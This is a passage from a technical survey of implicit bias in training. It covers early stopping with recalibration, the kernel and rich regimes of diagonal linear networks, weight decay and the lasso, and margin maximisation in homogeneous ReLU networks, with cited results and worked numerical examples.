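The case where $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio lies between the two regimes. In *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020) train on the first $p$ of many Gaussian features and calculate the error of the limit of gradient descent. The data become separable above a threshold for $p/n$ that is always below one half. In their example with logistic labels, the excess error is lowest at a value of $p/n$ above that threshold, because the signal gained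 from adding features outweighs the harm from fitting the noise. They compare different numbers of features but do not examine whether stopping early would reduce the error further at the same $p$.

### Choosing when to stop, and repairing the probabilities

People choose when to stop training using held-out data, often stopping at the lowest validation loss. This loss contains a calibration error, which adjusting the probabilities after training can remove, and a refinement error, which remains after the best adjustment. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) points out that the two errors reach their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimises neither. It proposes stopping when the estimated refinement error is lowest and then recalibrating. In its experiments, this lowered the test loss across several architectures and types of data.

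The usual adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number $T$ fitted on held-out data. For a linear classifier, this changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. It can therefore correct the overconfidence caused by a long training run but not the excess error from fitting wrong labels. $T$ must be fitted on held-out data because the best temperature on a separable training set is zero, which again makes the weights grow without bound. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) warns of the same failure whenever a classifier makes no mistakes on a calibration set that is too small.

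Temperature scaling also makes the choice of penalty less critical for calibration. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) compares a penalty tuned for the lowest loss with one tuned for the lowest error. After temperature scaling, the two have very similar calibration errors of around 0.1%, measured at a confidence of 0.75. The peak in miscalibration near the point where the model is just able to fit its data also disappears. These results concern calibration in the usual, weaker sense. The stricter error $C(w)$ vanishes only if the direction of the weights is also right.

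## Diagonal linear networks: how the size of the starting weights changes the solution

In a linear classifier the starting weights have a limited effect. Under the squared loss only their component perpendicular to the data survives training, and under the logistic loss even that becomes negligible in the end. The start matters much more when the coefficients of the predictor are products of weights, as in any network with more than one layer. The simplest such model is the diagonal linear network,

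$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

A diagonal linear network represents the same predictors as $w \cdot x$, and only the training differs. One can draw it as a two-layer network in which each hidden unit connects to a single input, so the weight matrices are diagonal. Each weight appears squared because two layers that start equal stay equal, so one number can represent both. The subtracted squares allow negative coefficients. They also let training start from the zero predictor with non-zero weights, by setting every $u_i$ and $v_i$ to the same starting size $\alpha$.

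### A squared penalty on the weights is an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients

Many pairs $(u_i, v_i)$ give the same coefficient $\beta_i$. The pair with the smallest $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ sets one of the two to zero, and its squared norm is then $|\beta_i|$. Hence

$$\min_{u,v}\; L(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2\right) \;=\; \min_\beta\; L(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\beta\|_1.$$

With the squared loss, the right side is the lasso, the standard method for finding predictors with few non-zero coefficients. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses this equivalence to analyse the penalised network. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalised solution becomes the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, whereas the same penalty on an ordinary linear model gives the fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm.

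With $D$ layers, $\beta_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$, and the smallest $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ that produces $\beta_i$ is $|\beta_i|^{2/D}$. Summed over $i$, this corresponds to the $\ell_{2/D}$ quasi-norm, which for $D > 2$ favours sparse predictors more strongly than the $\ell_1$ norm does. For example, suppose there are two training examples, $(0, 1, -1)$ with target 0 and $(1, 1.05, 1.05)$ with target 2.1. The predictors that fit both exactly form a line through $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(2.1, 0, 0)$. A two-layer network with a vanishing penalty selects $(0, 1, 1)$, which has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm on the line, 2 against 2.1 for $(2.1, 0, 0)$. With three layers, the network selects $(2.1, 0, 0)$ instead, because the sum of $|\beta_i|^{2/3}$ is $2.1^{2/3} \approx 1.64$ there and 2 at $(0, 1, 1)$.

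The penalised objective is not convex in $u$ and $v$. With two layers, every point with zero gradient is still either a global minimum or a saddle that a small nudge can escape. The saddles arise because the gradient in $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$, so it vanishes at $u_i = 0$ even where a larger $u_i$ would lower the objective. With three or more layers, the all-zero weights are a local minimum for every positive $\lambda$, because near zero the loss changes only with the $D$-th power of the weights while the penalty changes with their square. The explicit solution is independent of the starting weights only if the solver finds the global optimum.

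### The penalty that gradient flow minimises

Without a penalty, gradient flow on the two-layer model gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2u_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i}, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = 2v_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i}.$$

So $u_i$ is multiplied by some factor during training and $v_i$ is divided by the same factor. Their product stays at $\alpha^2$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is a combination of the inputs, as in any linear model, so the logarithm of the factor is a combination of the $i$-th entries of the inputs. Writing $x_{ni}$ for entry $i$ of example $n$, at every moment there are numbers $\nu_n$ such that

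$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh\Big(\sum_n \nu_n x_{ni}\Big).$$

In least squares from zero weights, the coefficients themselves are a combination of the inputs, and this identifies the smallest-norm fit. Here $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$ is such a combination. That is the first-order condition for minimising, among all perfect fits, a penalty whose derivative is $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, obtain the penalty by integrating:

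$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \sum_i \int_0^{\beta_i} \operatorname{arcsinh}\Big(\frac{s}{2\alpha^2}\Big)\, ds.$$

The penalty $Q_\alpha$ is strictly convex, so it has a single minimiser among the perfect fits, and gradient flow reaches that minimiser if it reaches a perfect fit. For coefficients much smaller than $\alpha^2$, each term is close to $\beta_i^2/(4\alpha^2)$, so $Q_\alpha$ is roughly proportional to the squared $\ell_2$ norm. For coefficients much larger than $\alpha^2$, each term is close to $|\beta_i|\left(\log(1/\alpha^2) + \log|\beta_i| - 1\right)$. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the first logarithm dominates, and $Q_\alpha$ is roughly proportional to the $\ell_1$ norm.

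For the single example $x = (1,2)$ with target $y = 5$, the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm is $(1,2)$, and the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(0, 2.5)$. Gradient flow ends where $2\alpha^2(\sinh \nu + 2\sinh 2\nu) = 5$. The table also gives the perfect fit whose weights $(u,v)$ lie nearest the start, because in least squares a penalty centred on the starting weights reproduced gradient descent exactly.

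| Starting size $\alpha$ | Gradient flow | Fit with weights nearest the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $(1.00,\ 2.00)$ | $(1.00,\ 2.00)$ |
| 1 | $(0.92,\ 2.04)$ | $(0.82,\ 2.09)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.16,\ 2.42)$ | $(0.03,\ 2.48)$ |
| 0.01 | $(0.016,\ 2.49)$ | $(0.0004,\ 2.50)$ |

The two columns agree at the extremes but not in between. For small $\alpha$, the first coefficient shrinks like $\alpha$ under gradient flow and like $\alpha^2$ under the centred penalty. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the two penalties are not rescalings of each other. Distance in weight space therefore doesn't explain which solution gradient flow reaches once the model has two layers.

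Centring the explicit penalty far from zero also removes its preference for sparse predictors. This affects continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and the usual penalty pulls the weights towards those from the previous task. Karpel, Evron and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, point out that a squared penalty of this kind on a diagonal network no longer acts like an $\ell_1$ penalty. They reweight it to penalise changing a coefficient's sign or activating a new coefficient more than keeping an old one. When the true predictor is sparse enough, a model trained with their version learns substantially faster than one trained with $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ penalties on the change in coefficients, but has some bias after very many tasks.

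### Kernel and rich regimes

The identity $(u_i^2 + v_i^2)^2 = \beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4$ turns the training equations into one for the coefficients alone:

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = -4\sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i}.$$

The square root acts as a separate learning rate for each coefficient. If $\alpha$ is large, every coefficient has nearly the same rate, $8\alpha^2$, and training is ordinary gradient flow on a linear model. If $\alpha$ is small, the rate is nearly proportional to the size of the coefficient. A coefficient that becomes larger than the others early in training then grows faster and faster, and it can fit the data while the others are still near zero.

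These are the two simplest cases of a distinction that applies to networks generally. In the kernel regime, the weights move so little relative to their size that a first-order expansion of the network around its starting weights stays accurate. Training then fits a linear model whose features are the initial gradients of the output with respect to the weights. For squared loss, it selects a smallest-norm fit in those features. In the diagonal network, the features of $x$ are $(2\alpha x, -2\alpha x)$, so the result is the $\ell_2$ fit. With $\alpha = 10$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ each need to change by only about 0.05, or half a percent, to produce a coefficient of 2. In the rich regime, the features change during training, and the resulting preference need not correspond to any fixed set of features, as the preference for a small $\ell_1$ norm shows.

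Woodworth and colleagues credit Chizat and co-authors with showing that large starting weights lead to the kernel regime in a broad class of homogeneous networks. Their own analysis covers all starting sizes between the extremes. They find that a starting size that grows polynomially with the desired accuracy is enough to approximate the $\ell_2$ fit, but approximating the $\ell_1$ fit can require exponentially small starting weights.

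The example $(1,2)$ doesn't show this, because its second entry is twice the first. With $x = (1, 1.1)$ and target 2.75, the $\ell_1$ fit is still $(0, 2.5)$, but gradient flow with $\alpha = 0.01$ ends at $(0.75, 1.82)$. Shrinking the first coefficient to 1% of the second requires $\alpha \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-11}$. The two coefficients grow at exponential rates that differ by only 10%, so the weights have to start extremely close to zero for the second coefficient to be much larger than the first by the end of training.

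The preference for sparsity helps when the true predictor is sparse. If $r$ of its $d$ coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are Gaussian, the $\ell_1$ fit needs on the order of $r \log d$ examples to predict well, while the $\ell_2$ fit needs on the order of $d$. In simulations, Woodworth and colleagues found that $\alpha$ had to be extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum for the $\ell_1$ fit, but could be much larger with a few more examples. Very small starting weights also slow training, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting size that still gives good predictions.

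The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter. If these sizes differ between coefficients, large starting weights lead to a weighted $\ell_2$ norm that penalises a coefficient less when its weights started larger. This effect disappears as the overall size goes to zero, where the limit is the plain $\ell_1$ norm.

### More layers, uneven layers and wide layers

With $D \geq 3$ layers the same derivation gives

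$$\beta_i = \alpha^D\left[(1 - z_i)^{-D/(D-2)} - (1 + z_i)^{-D/(D-2)}\right],$$

where $z$ is again a combination of the inputs. The bracket becomes infinite at $z_i = 1$, a finite value. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the largest entry of $z$ approaches 1 and its coefficient can reach any size, while coefficients whose $z_i$ stays below 1 are of order $\alpha^D$. The approach to the $\ell_1$ fit is therefore polynomial in $\alpha$. In the example $(1, 1.1)$, three layers bring the first coefficient down to 1% of the second at $\alpha \approx 0.033$, instead of $1.6\times10^{-11}$ with two.

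Woodworth and colleagues show that, at every depth, gradient flow selects the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm as the starting weights shrink to zero. An explicit penalty on the weights instead favours the solution with the smallest $\ell_{2/D}$ quasi-norm, where $D$ is the number of layers. With three or more layers, the two methods can therefore select different predictors even in the limit where they are most likely to agree. For the pair of examples given earlier, gradient flow on a three-layer network with tiny starting weights ends near $(0,1,1)$, while a penalty whose strength shrinks to zero selects $(2.1,0,0)$ if the solver finds the global optimum.

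Real training takes finite steps on random batches. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the result for small starts to gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent at any depth. They give conditions on the step sizes and bound how much the step sizes alter the preference. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that for deep and for general two-layer diagonal networks, an infinitesimal start leads to a preference for solutions with a small modified $\ell_1$ norm.

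So far both layers have started at the same size. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, drop this assumption and give the two layers separate weights $a$ and $b$, with $\beta_i = a_i^+ b_i^+ - a_i^- b_i^-$. They start the positive and negative halves equal, so that the predictor is again zero. The implicit penalty keeps its form, but $\alpha^2$ becomes the average of the two squared starting weights, $(a^2+b^2)/2$. They describe the start by a scale, the product $|a||b|$, and a shape

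$$s = \frac{|b|-|a|}{|b|+|a|},$$

which is zero for balanced layers. The scale divided by $1 - s^2$ then determines the regime.

A product of 0.01 can come from two weights of 0.1 or from one of 1 and one of 0.01. On the example $(1,2)$ with target 5, the balanced start leads to $(0.16, 2.42)$ and the unbalanced one to $(0.81, 2.09)$. When one layer starts much larger than the other, only the small layer changes much relative to its size at first, and the model is nearly linear in that layer. Azulay and colleagues simulated sparse regression with 100 examples, 1,000 inputs and five non-zero coefficients. As the shape approached 1, the test error stayed high even when the starting scale was very small. They take this as support for balanced starting weights, which common initialisation schemes roughly provide.

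Width has a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues let each coefficient be a sum of $k$ products of independent Gaussian weights of size $\alpha$. The products partly cancel, so the starting coefficients are of order $\alpha^2\sqrt k$, but the regime depends on $\alpha^2 k$. A wide model can therefore begin with almost zero output and still train in the kernel regime.

### Classification: starting size against training accuracy

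In separable classification the weights grow without bound as training continues. The formula $\beta_i = 2\alpha^2\sinh(\sum_n \nu_n x_{ni})$ still holds, since its derivation works for any loss, but the coefficients eventually become large compared with $\alpha^2$, whatever $\alpha$ was. For two layers, gradient flow converges to the direction with the largest $\ell_1$ margin, regardless of the starting size. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, trace this independence from the starting size to work by Gunasekar and co-authors (2018), among others. In the limit, gradient flow agrees with a squared penalty on the weights whose strength goes to zero.

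Training never reaches the limit, though, and the starting size still matters at any finite loss. With the single example $x = (1,2)$, label $+1$ and the exponential loss, the coefficients at score $s$ are the same as in the regression problem with target $s$, and their direction depends only on $s/\alpha^2$. In the table, a ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ of 0.5 is the $\ell_2$ direction and a ratio of 0 is the $\ell_1$ direction.

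| $s/\alpha^2$ | $\beta_1/\beta_2$ | Loss from $\alpha = 0.1$ | Loss from $\alpha = 1$ | Loss from $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.007 | $10^{-217}$ |
| 500 | 0.064 | 0.007 | $10^{-217}$ | $10^{-21{,}715}$ |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | $10^{-217}$ | $10^{-21{,}715}$ | $10^{-2{,}171{,}472}$ |

Moroshko and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for any separable dataset and any depth $D \geq 2$. They let $\alpha$ go to infinity and the final loss $\epsilon$ go to zero together. If $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows more slowly than $\alpha^D$, the classifier tends to the maximum $\ell_2$ margin. The boundary of the kernel regime lies at

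$$\epsilon = e^{-\Theta(\alpha^D)},$$

where $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows in proportion to $\alpha^D$. If the ratio $\alpha^D/\log(1/\epsilon)$ tends to a constant $\mu$, the classifier minimises an intermediate penalty of the same family as $Q_\alpha$, with $\mu$ in the role of $\alpha^D$, subject to signed scores of at least 1. If $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows faster than $\alpha^D$, the result is the maximum $\ell_1$ margin.

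The last two results need a stability condition. Roughly, any example that is not a support vector of the final classifier must keep a score clearly above the minimum throughout later training. For three or more layers the condition often fails, because the true limit at a fixed $\alpha$ is a stationary point of the $\ell_{2/D}$ problem, which need not have the largest $\ell_1$ margin. In the three-layer simulations of Moroshko and colleagues, the classifier first approached the maximum $\ell_2$ margin, then stayed near the predicted path for a while before turning towards the maximum $\ell_{2/3}$ margin. One run with small starting weights ended in a local minimum.

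Their two-layer simulations used three training points in three dimensions. From $\alpha = 100$, the classifier did not move visibly away from the maximum $\ell_2$ margin until the loss fell to about $10^{-8700}$. Even from $\alpha = 1$, getting close to the $\ell_1$ limit took a loss of about $10^{-434}$, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic. Smaller starts and more layers reduced the required accuracy. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that at realistic starting sizes and losses, neither the kernel limit nor the rich limit describes the classifier, even in tiny problems. This is a stronger reason for caution than the slow $1/\log t$ convergence of logistic regression, where the intermediate classifiers approach the same margin from every start on a similar timescale, because here a large start leads first to one maximum-margin solution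 and only much later to another.

### Weight decay shrinks the effective starting size

Adding weight decay at rate $\lambda$ changes the picture in a way that one can calculate exactly. Every weight now also shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the product $u_i v_i$ is $\alpha^2e^{-2\lambda t}$ instead of staying at $\alpha^2$. The formula for the coefficients holds with

$$\alpha_t = \alpha e^{-\lambda t}$$

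in place of $\alpha$. Decay therefore moves the implicit penalty from $\ell_2$ towards $\ell_1$ while training runs. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove this for a broader class of models and show that the effect outlasts the decay. If decay stops at time $T$ and training then reaches a perfect fit, the fit is the one that plain gradient flow would have found from starting size $\alpha e^{-\lambda T}$.

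In the regression example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, switching decay off at $T = 230$ gives $(0.16, 2.42)$, and switching it off at $T = 460$ gives $(0.016, 2.49)$. The solution therefore depends on a penalty that is no longer in the objective. Jacobs and colleagues also turned decay off during training in larger models whose weights enter as products. When they fine-tuned an image transformer on ImageNet and turned decay off halfway, validation accuracy was in some cases more than one percentage point higher than with constant decay at a similar level of sparsity. Their theory covers such models only under additional assumptions about how the layers align.

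If weight decay stays on with a small coefficient $\lambda$, training has two stages, as *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves for regression under regularity conditions. The weights first follow the unpenalised flow to a perfect fit. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along the set of perfect fits towards smaller norm. The order of the limits $\lambda \to 0$ and $t \to \infty$ therefore matters. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, taking $\lambda \to 0$ first gives $(0.92, 2.04)$, and taking $t \to \infty$ first gives $(0, 2.5)$. The general theorem guarantees only that the drift leads to a stationary point of the norm on the set of perfect fits.

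For classification, weight decay removes the need for an extremely small loss. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, study large starting weights of size $\alpha$ with a small decay rate $\lambda$ that falls as a power of $\alpha$. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, the two-layer diagonal network has the maximum $\ell_2$ margin at time $\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$. By time $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, it is close to a KKT point of the smallest-norm problem, whose global optimum has the maximum $\ell_1$ margin. The switch is this sharp because, by the formula for $\alpha_t$, the effective starting size falls from $\alpha^c$, which is large, to $\alpha^{-c}$, which is small, between these two times.

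On the single example $(1,2)$ with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the effective size falls to 0.1 at about $t = 4{,}600$. The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ is then about 0.05, and the training loss has stayed above roughly $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Without decay, reaching the same direction would require a loss of about $10^{-36{,}000}$.

Whether the switch improves predictions depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained the network on 256 points, each with 100,000 inputs of $\pm1$, only three of which determined the label. The network soon fitted the training data but predicted poorly, and much later its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. They then generated 32 points whose classes were far apart in $\ell_2$ distance along a direction involving many inputs. Test accuracy reached 100% early, then fell to nearly 50% after the switch because the $\ell_1$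 preference led to a worse classifier.

Stopping time can also act as an $\ell_1$ penalty, when the start is small. Under the squared loss the gradient is linear in $\beta$, so its integral up to time $t$ equals $t$ times the gradient at the average of the coefficients so far, $\bar\beta$. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\beta_i$ then shows that, for tiny $\alpha$, a coefficient that has grown to ordinary size satisfies

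$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i}(\bar\beta)\right| \approx \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2t},$$

while for coefficients still near zero the left side is no larger than the right. These are the optimality conditions of the lasso. The averaged coefficients therefore behave like a lasso solution whose penalty is the sum of an explicit part from weight decay and an implicit part from stopping early. In the example with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, both coefficients stay near zero until about $t = 0.23$, just as a strong enough lasso penalty sets them both to zero.

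*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) describes precisely how the averaged training path matches the lasso path as the starting size tends to zero. The match is exact if each lasso coefficient, divided by the implicit part of the penalty, changes monotonically as that part weakens. The match can fail when a coefficient grows and later returns to zero, because the average still includes its earlier values. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four inputs. In the cases Berthier plots, the lasso objective of the averaged path was within 4% of its minimum even when the condition failed.

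## Deep ReLU networks: what each route guarantees when the problem is not convex

A diagonal linear network computes a linear predictor, so one can follow each coefficient through training. This is no longer possible with ReLU units between the layers. Most of what researchers can still prove about deep networks depends on how the output changes when all the weights grow by the same factor.

### Homogeneous networks and their margin

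Consider a single hidden unit, $f(x; w) = v\max(a\cdot x, 0)$, whose weights $w$ are the number $v$ and the vector $a$. Multiplying all the weights by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^2$. Each further layer contributes another factor of $c$, so a ReLU network with $D$ layers and no biases satisfies

$$f(x; cw) = c^D f(x; w).$$

Such a network is homogeneous of degree $D$. Convolutions and max-pooling keep the property, and so do biases in the first layer, which are weights on a constant input. A bias in a later layer breaks it. For example, in $v\max(a\cdot x,0) + b$, doubling all the parameters quadruples the first term but doubles $b$. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also breaks it, because the two routes to the output pass through different numbers of weights.

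The length of the weight vector changes the scores of a homogeneous network but not its labels, as in a linear classifier. The scores grow like $\|w\|^D$, so the normalised margin is $\min_i z_i/\|w\|^D$. As for a linear classifier, making it as large as possible amounts to solving

$$\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i(w) \geq 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

This is the maximum-margin problem in the space of weights, and the architecture determines what a small weight norm implies about the function. In a two-layer network $\sum_j v_j \max(a_j\cdot x, 0)$, doubling $a_j$ and halving $v_j$ leaves every output unchanged. Among such rescalings, the squared norm is smallest when $|v_j| = \|a_j\|$, where it equals $2\sum_j |v_j|\|a_j\|$. The same balancing turned a squared penalty into an $\ell_1$ penalty for diagonal networks. However, the constraints are not convex in $w$, so a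 point that meets the first-order conditions need not be a minimum.

### A vanishing penalty, provided the solver succeeds

With an explicit penalty, the theorem about minimisers holds without convexity. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Regularization Matters* that if a homogeneous network can separate the data, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of the penalised logistic risk tends to the largest possible value as $\lambda \to 0$. The result holds for any depth and width, for any norm raised to any positive power, and for multiclass cross-entropy.

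The argument is the one Rosset and colleagues used for linear classifiers, which compares the losses of two weight vectors of equal length. The only change is that the scores now grow like the $D$-th power of the length. For the exponential loss, a global minimiser of length $r$ has a normalised margin $\gamma_\lambda$ that falls short of the best possible value $\gamma^*$ by at most

$$\gamma^* - \gamma_\lambda \;\leq\; \frac{\ln n}{r^D}.$$

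As before, $r$ tends to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which closes the gap. Nothing in this comparison uses convexity.

The inequality guarantees little at ordinary penalty strengths. With 60,000 examples, $\ln n$ is 11, so a margin within 10% of the best is guaranteed only once $r^D\gamma^*$ reaches 110 and the risk is below $e^{-110}$. At a minimiser, the penalty's pull towards zero balances the loss's outward pull, so $2\lambda r^2$ equals $D$ times the average of $z_ie^{-z_i}$. For a four-layer network with $r > 1$, this puts $\lambda$ below about $10^{-45}$. The margin may be good at much larger $\lambda$, but the theorem doesn't show this.

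A large margin is worth having because it limits the test error. For a ReLU network of depth $D$ and inputs of length at most $C$, Wei and colleagues bound the error in the limit $\lambda\to0$ by a constant times

$$\frac{C}{\gamma^* D^{(D-1)/2}\sqrt n}$$

plus smaller terms. The factor in $D$ makes depth look more useful than it is, since $\gamma^*$ also tends to shrink when more layers share the same total norm. Width doesn't appear in the bound at all. Widening the layers can only increase $\gamma^*$, because the larger network can always set its extra weights to zero. Margin arguments of this kind also let them show that a penalised network can learn some problems from fewer examples than a kernel method needs.

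All of these results concern a global minimiser, which gradient descent on a non-convex objective may never find. An approximate minimiser is enough for the margin result, provided its objective value is close to the global minimum. Wei and colleagues prove that training reaches such a value in one idealised case, a two-layer network of infinite width. They use gradient flow with a little uniform noise, which in effect continually re-initialises a tiny fraction of the hidden units, so that some unit always points in a useful direction. This comes within $\epsilon$ of the minimum in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the input dimension. The proof requires differentiable units, which rules out the ReLU, and Wei and colleagues leave finite networks to future work.

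They also trained a finite two-layer network on 200 examples in 20 dimensions, once with $\lambda = 5\times10^{-4}$ and once without a penalty, starting from the same large weights. Training error reached zero within the first 50 of 20,000 steps. The penalised networks ended with larger margins and better test accuracy on average over 20 trials. Without the penalty, few hidden units changed which training examples activated them, a sign of the kernel regime. So a moderate penalty can help even when training is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, although one synthetic task is limited evidence.

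### Why the margin rises without a penalty

The implicit route has the opposite strengths. Its theorems describe what training actually does, but they promise less about the result. The main one comes from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They write the exponential loss as a sum, $S = \sum_i e^{-z_i}$, and assume that it falls below 1 at some time during training. Every signed score is then positive, so the network classifies all the training data correctly. From that time on, they track a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

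$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\ln(1/S)}{\|w\|^D},$$

which is at most $\ln n/\|w\|^D$ below the true one. They prove that under gradient flow $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases, and that it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights changes.

The proof that it never decreases takes three steps. Differentiating $z_i(cw) = c^D z_i(w)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $w\cdot\nabla z_i = Dz_i$. Each $e^{-z_i}$ is at most $S$, so each $z_i$ is at least $\ln(1/S)$, and therefore

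$$w\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = D\sum_i e^{-z_i}z_i \;\geq\; D\,S\ln(1/S).$$

Next, the loss falls at the rate $\|dw/dt\|^2$. This is at least the square of the outward part of the velocity alone:

$$-\frac{dS}{dt} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\|w\|^2}\left(w\cdot\frac{dw}{dt}\right)^2 = \left(w\cdot\frac{dw}{dt}\right)\frac{d\ln\|w\|}{dt}.$$

Combining the two and dividing by $S\ln(1/S)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\ln(1/S) \;\geq\; D\,\frac{d}{dt}\ln\|w\|,$$

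so the logarithm of $\tilde\gamma$ cannot fall. If the weights only grew along a fixed ray, the scores would rise in proportion to $\|w\|^D$ and the margin would stay the same. Any sideways movement lowers the loss further without adding length, and that is where the gain in margin comes from.

The weights grow without bound, like $(\ln t)^{1/D}$, and the loss falls like $1/\big(t(\ln t)^{2-2/D}\big)$. For $D=1$ these are the rates of logistic regression. Since $\tilde\gamma$ is bounded above, it can only pay for a limited amount of sideways movement, measured against the growth of $\ln\|w\|$. At some arbitrarily late times, the weights must therefore point almost exactly along the negative gradient $\sum_i e^{-z_i}\nabla z_i$. Its coefficients are positive and concentrate on the examples with the smallest scores. After rescaling so that the smallest score is 1, any limiting direction satisfies

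$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla z_i(w), \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \text{ whenever } z_i(w) > 1.$$

These are the KKT conditions of the maximum-margin problem. In a linear classifier, $\nabla z_i$ is $y_ix_i$, and the conditions reduce to those of the support vector machine. For deep networks, Lyu and Li point out that the limit is the maximum-margin solution of a linear classifier whose features are the network's gradients at the limit. The kernel regime also leads to a linear classifier on gradient features, but it uses the gradients at the start of training.

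The result also holds for the logistic and cross-entropy losses. For networks with ReLU units, which have no derivative at zero, it covers only gradient flow. Lyu and Li prove a version for gradient descent with small steps, but it requires the network to be twice differentiable.

Their theorem leaves open whether the direction converges. They construct a smooth homogeneous function for which it doesn't, because the weights circle forever as they grow. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that this cannot happen for any homogeneous network built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. These networks are definable functions, which cannot oscillate infinitely often. The curve that $w/\|w\|$ traces has finite length for them, so the direction has a limit and the normalised score of every training example converges. If the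 network's gradients are also locally Lipschitz, which holds for squared ReLU units but not plain ones, the gradient of the loss eventually stays aligned with the weights, rather than aligning only at selected times.

### The margin in trained image classifiers

Lyu and Li checked the prediction on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by training a four-layer convolutional network with biases only in the first layer, using stochastic gradient descent without momentum. With a constant step size of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The margin, here the smallest score divided by the product of the layers' norms, then rose very slowly, to about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs. Lyu and Li therefore also tried a schedule that enlarges the step as the loss falls, which gave the following results.

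| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.65\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | $9.50\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.18\times10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold after the network had fitted the data, while test accuracy fell slightly. The last row required special arithmetic. An ordinary run would stop near the top of the table, with the margin still rising quickly and far from a limit.

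Robustness did improve. Dividing the normalised margin by a bound on how fast the normalised score can change with the input gives a lower limit on how far one must move an image to change its predicted label. On test images, networks from later in training withstood larger perturbations better, at least up to epoch 935. For perturbations of length below about 0.2, the networks' results on these images were almost indistinguishable.

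On CIFAR-10, Lyu and Li trained a modified VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, with either a constant step size of 0.1 or the loss-based schedule. The margin rose in both cases, and test accuracy again changed only slightly during the long runs. The margin still rose on both datasets when they repeated the training with biases in every layer, which breaks homogeneity.

Ji and Telgarsky looked at the margins of all the CIFAR-10 training images instead of only the smallest. In a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous of degree 5, the margins settled as the loss fell. They also settled in unmodified DenseNet and ResNet networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because they have skip connections and biases. All of these runs used stochastic gradient descent, which the theorem doesn't cover either.

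### How far a KKT point can be from the best margin

None of these experiments shows that the margin approaches its largest possible value, because nobody knows that value for a network of realistic size. In a tiny network one can compute it. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, take two positive examples, $x_1 = (1, \tfrac14)$ and $x_2 = (-1, \tfrac14)$, and a network with two hidden units,

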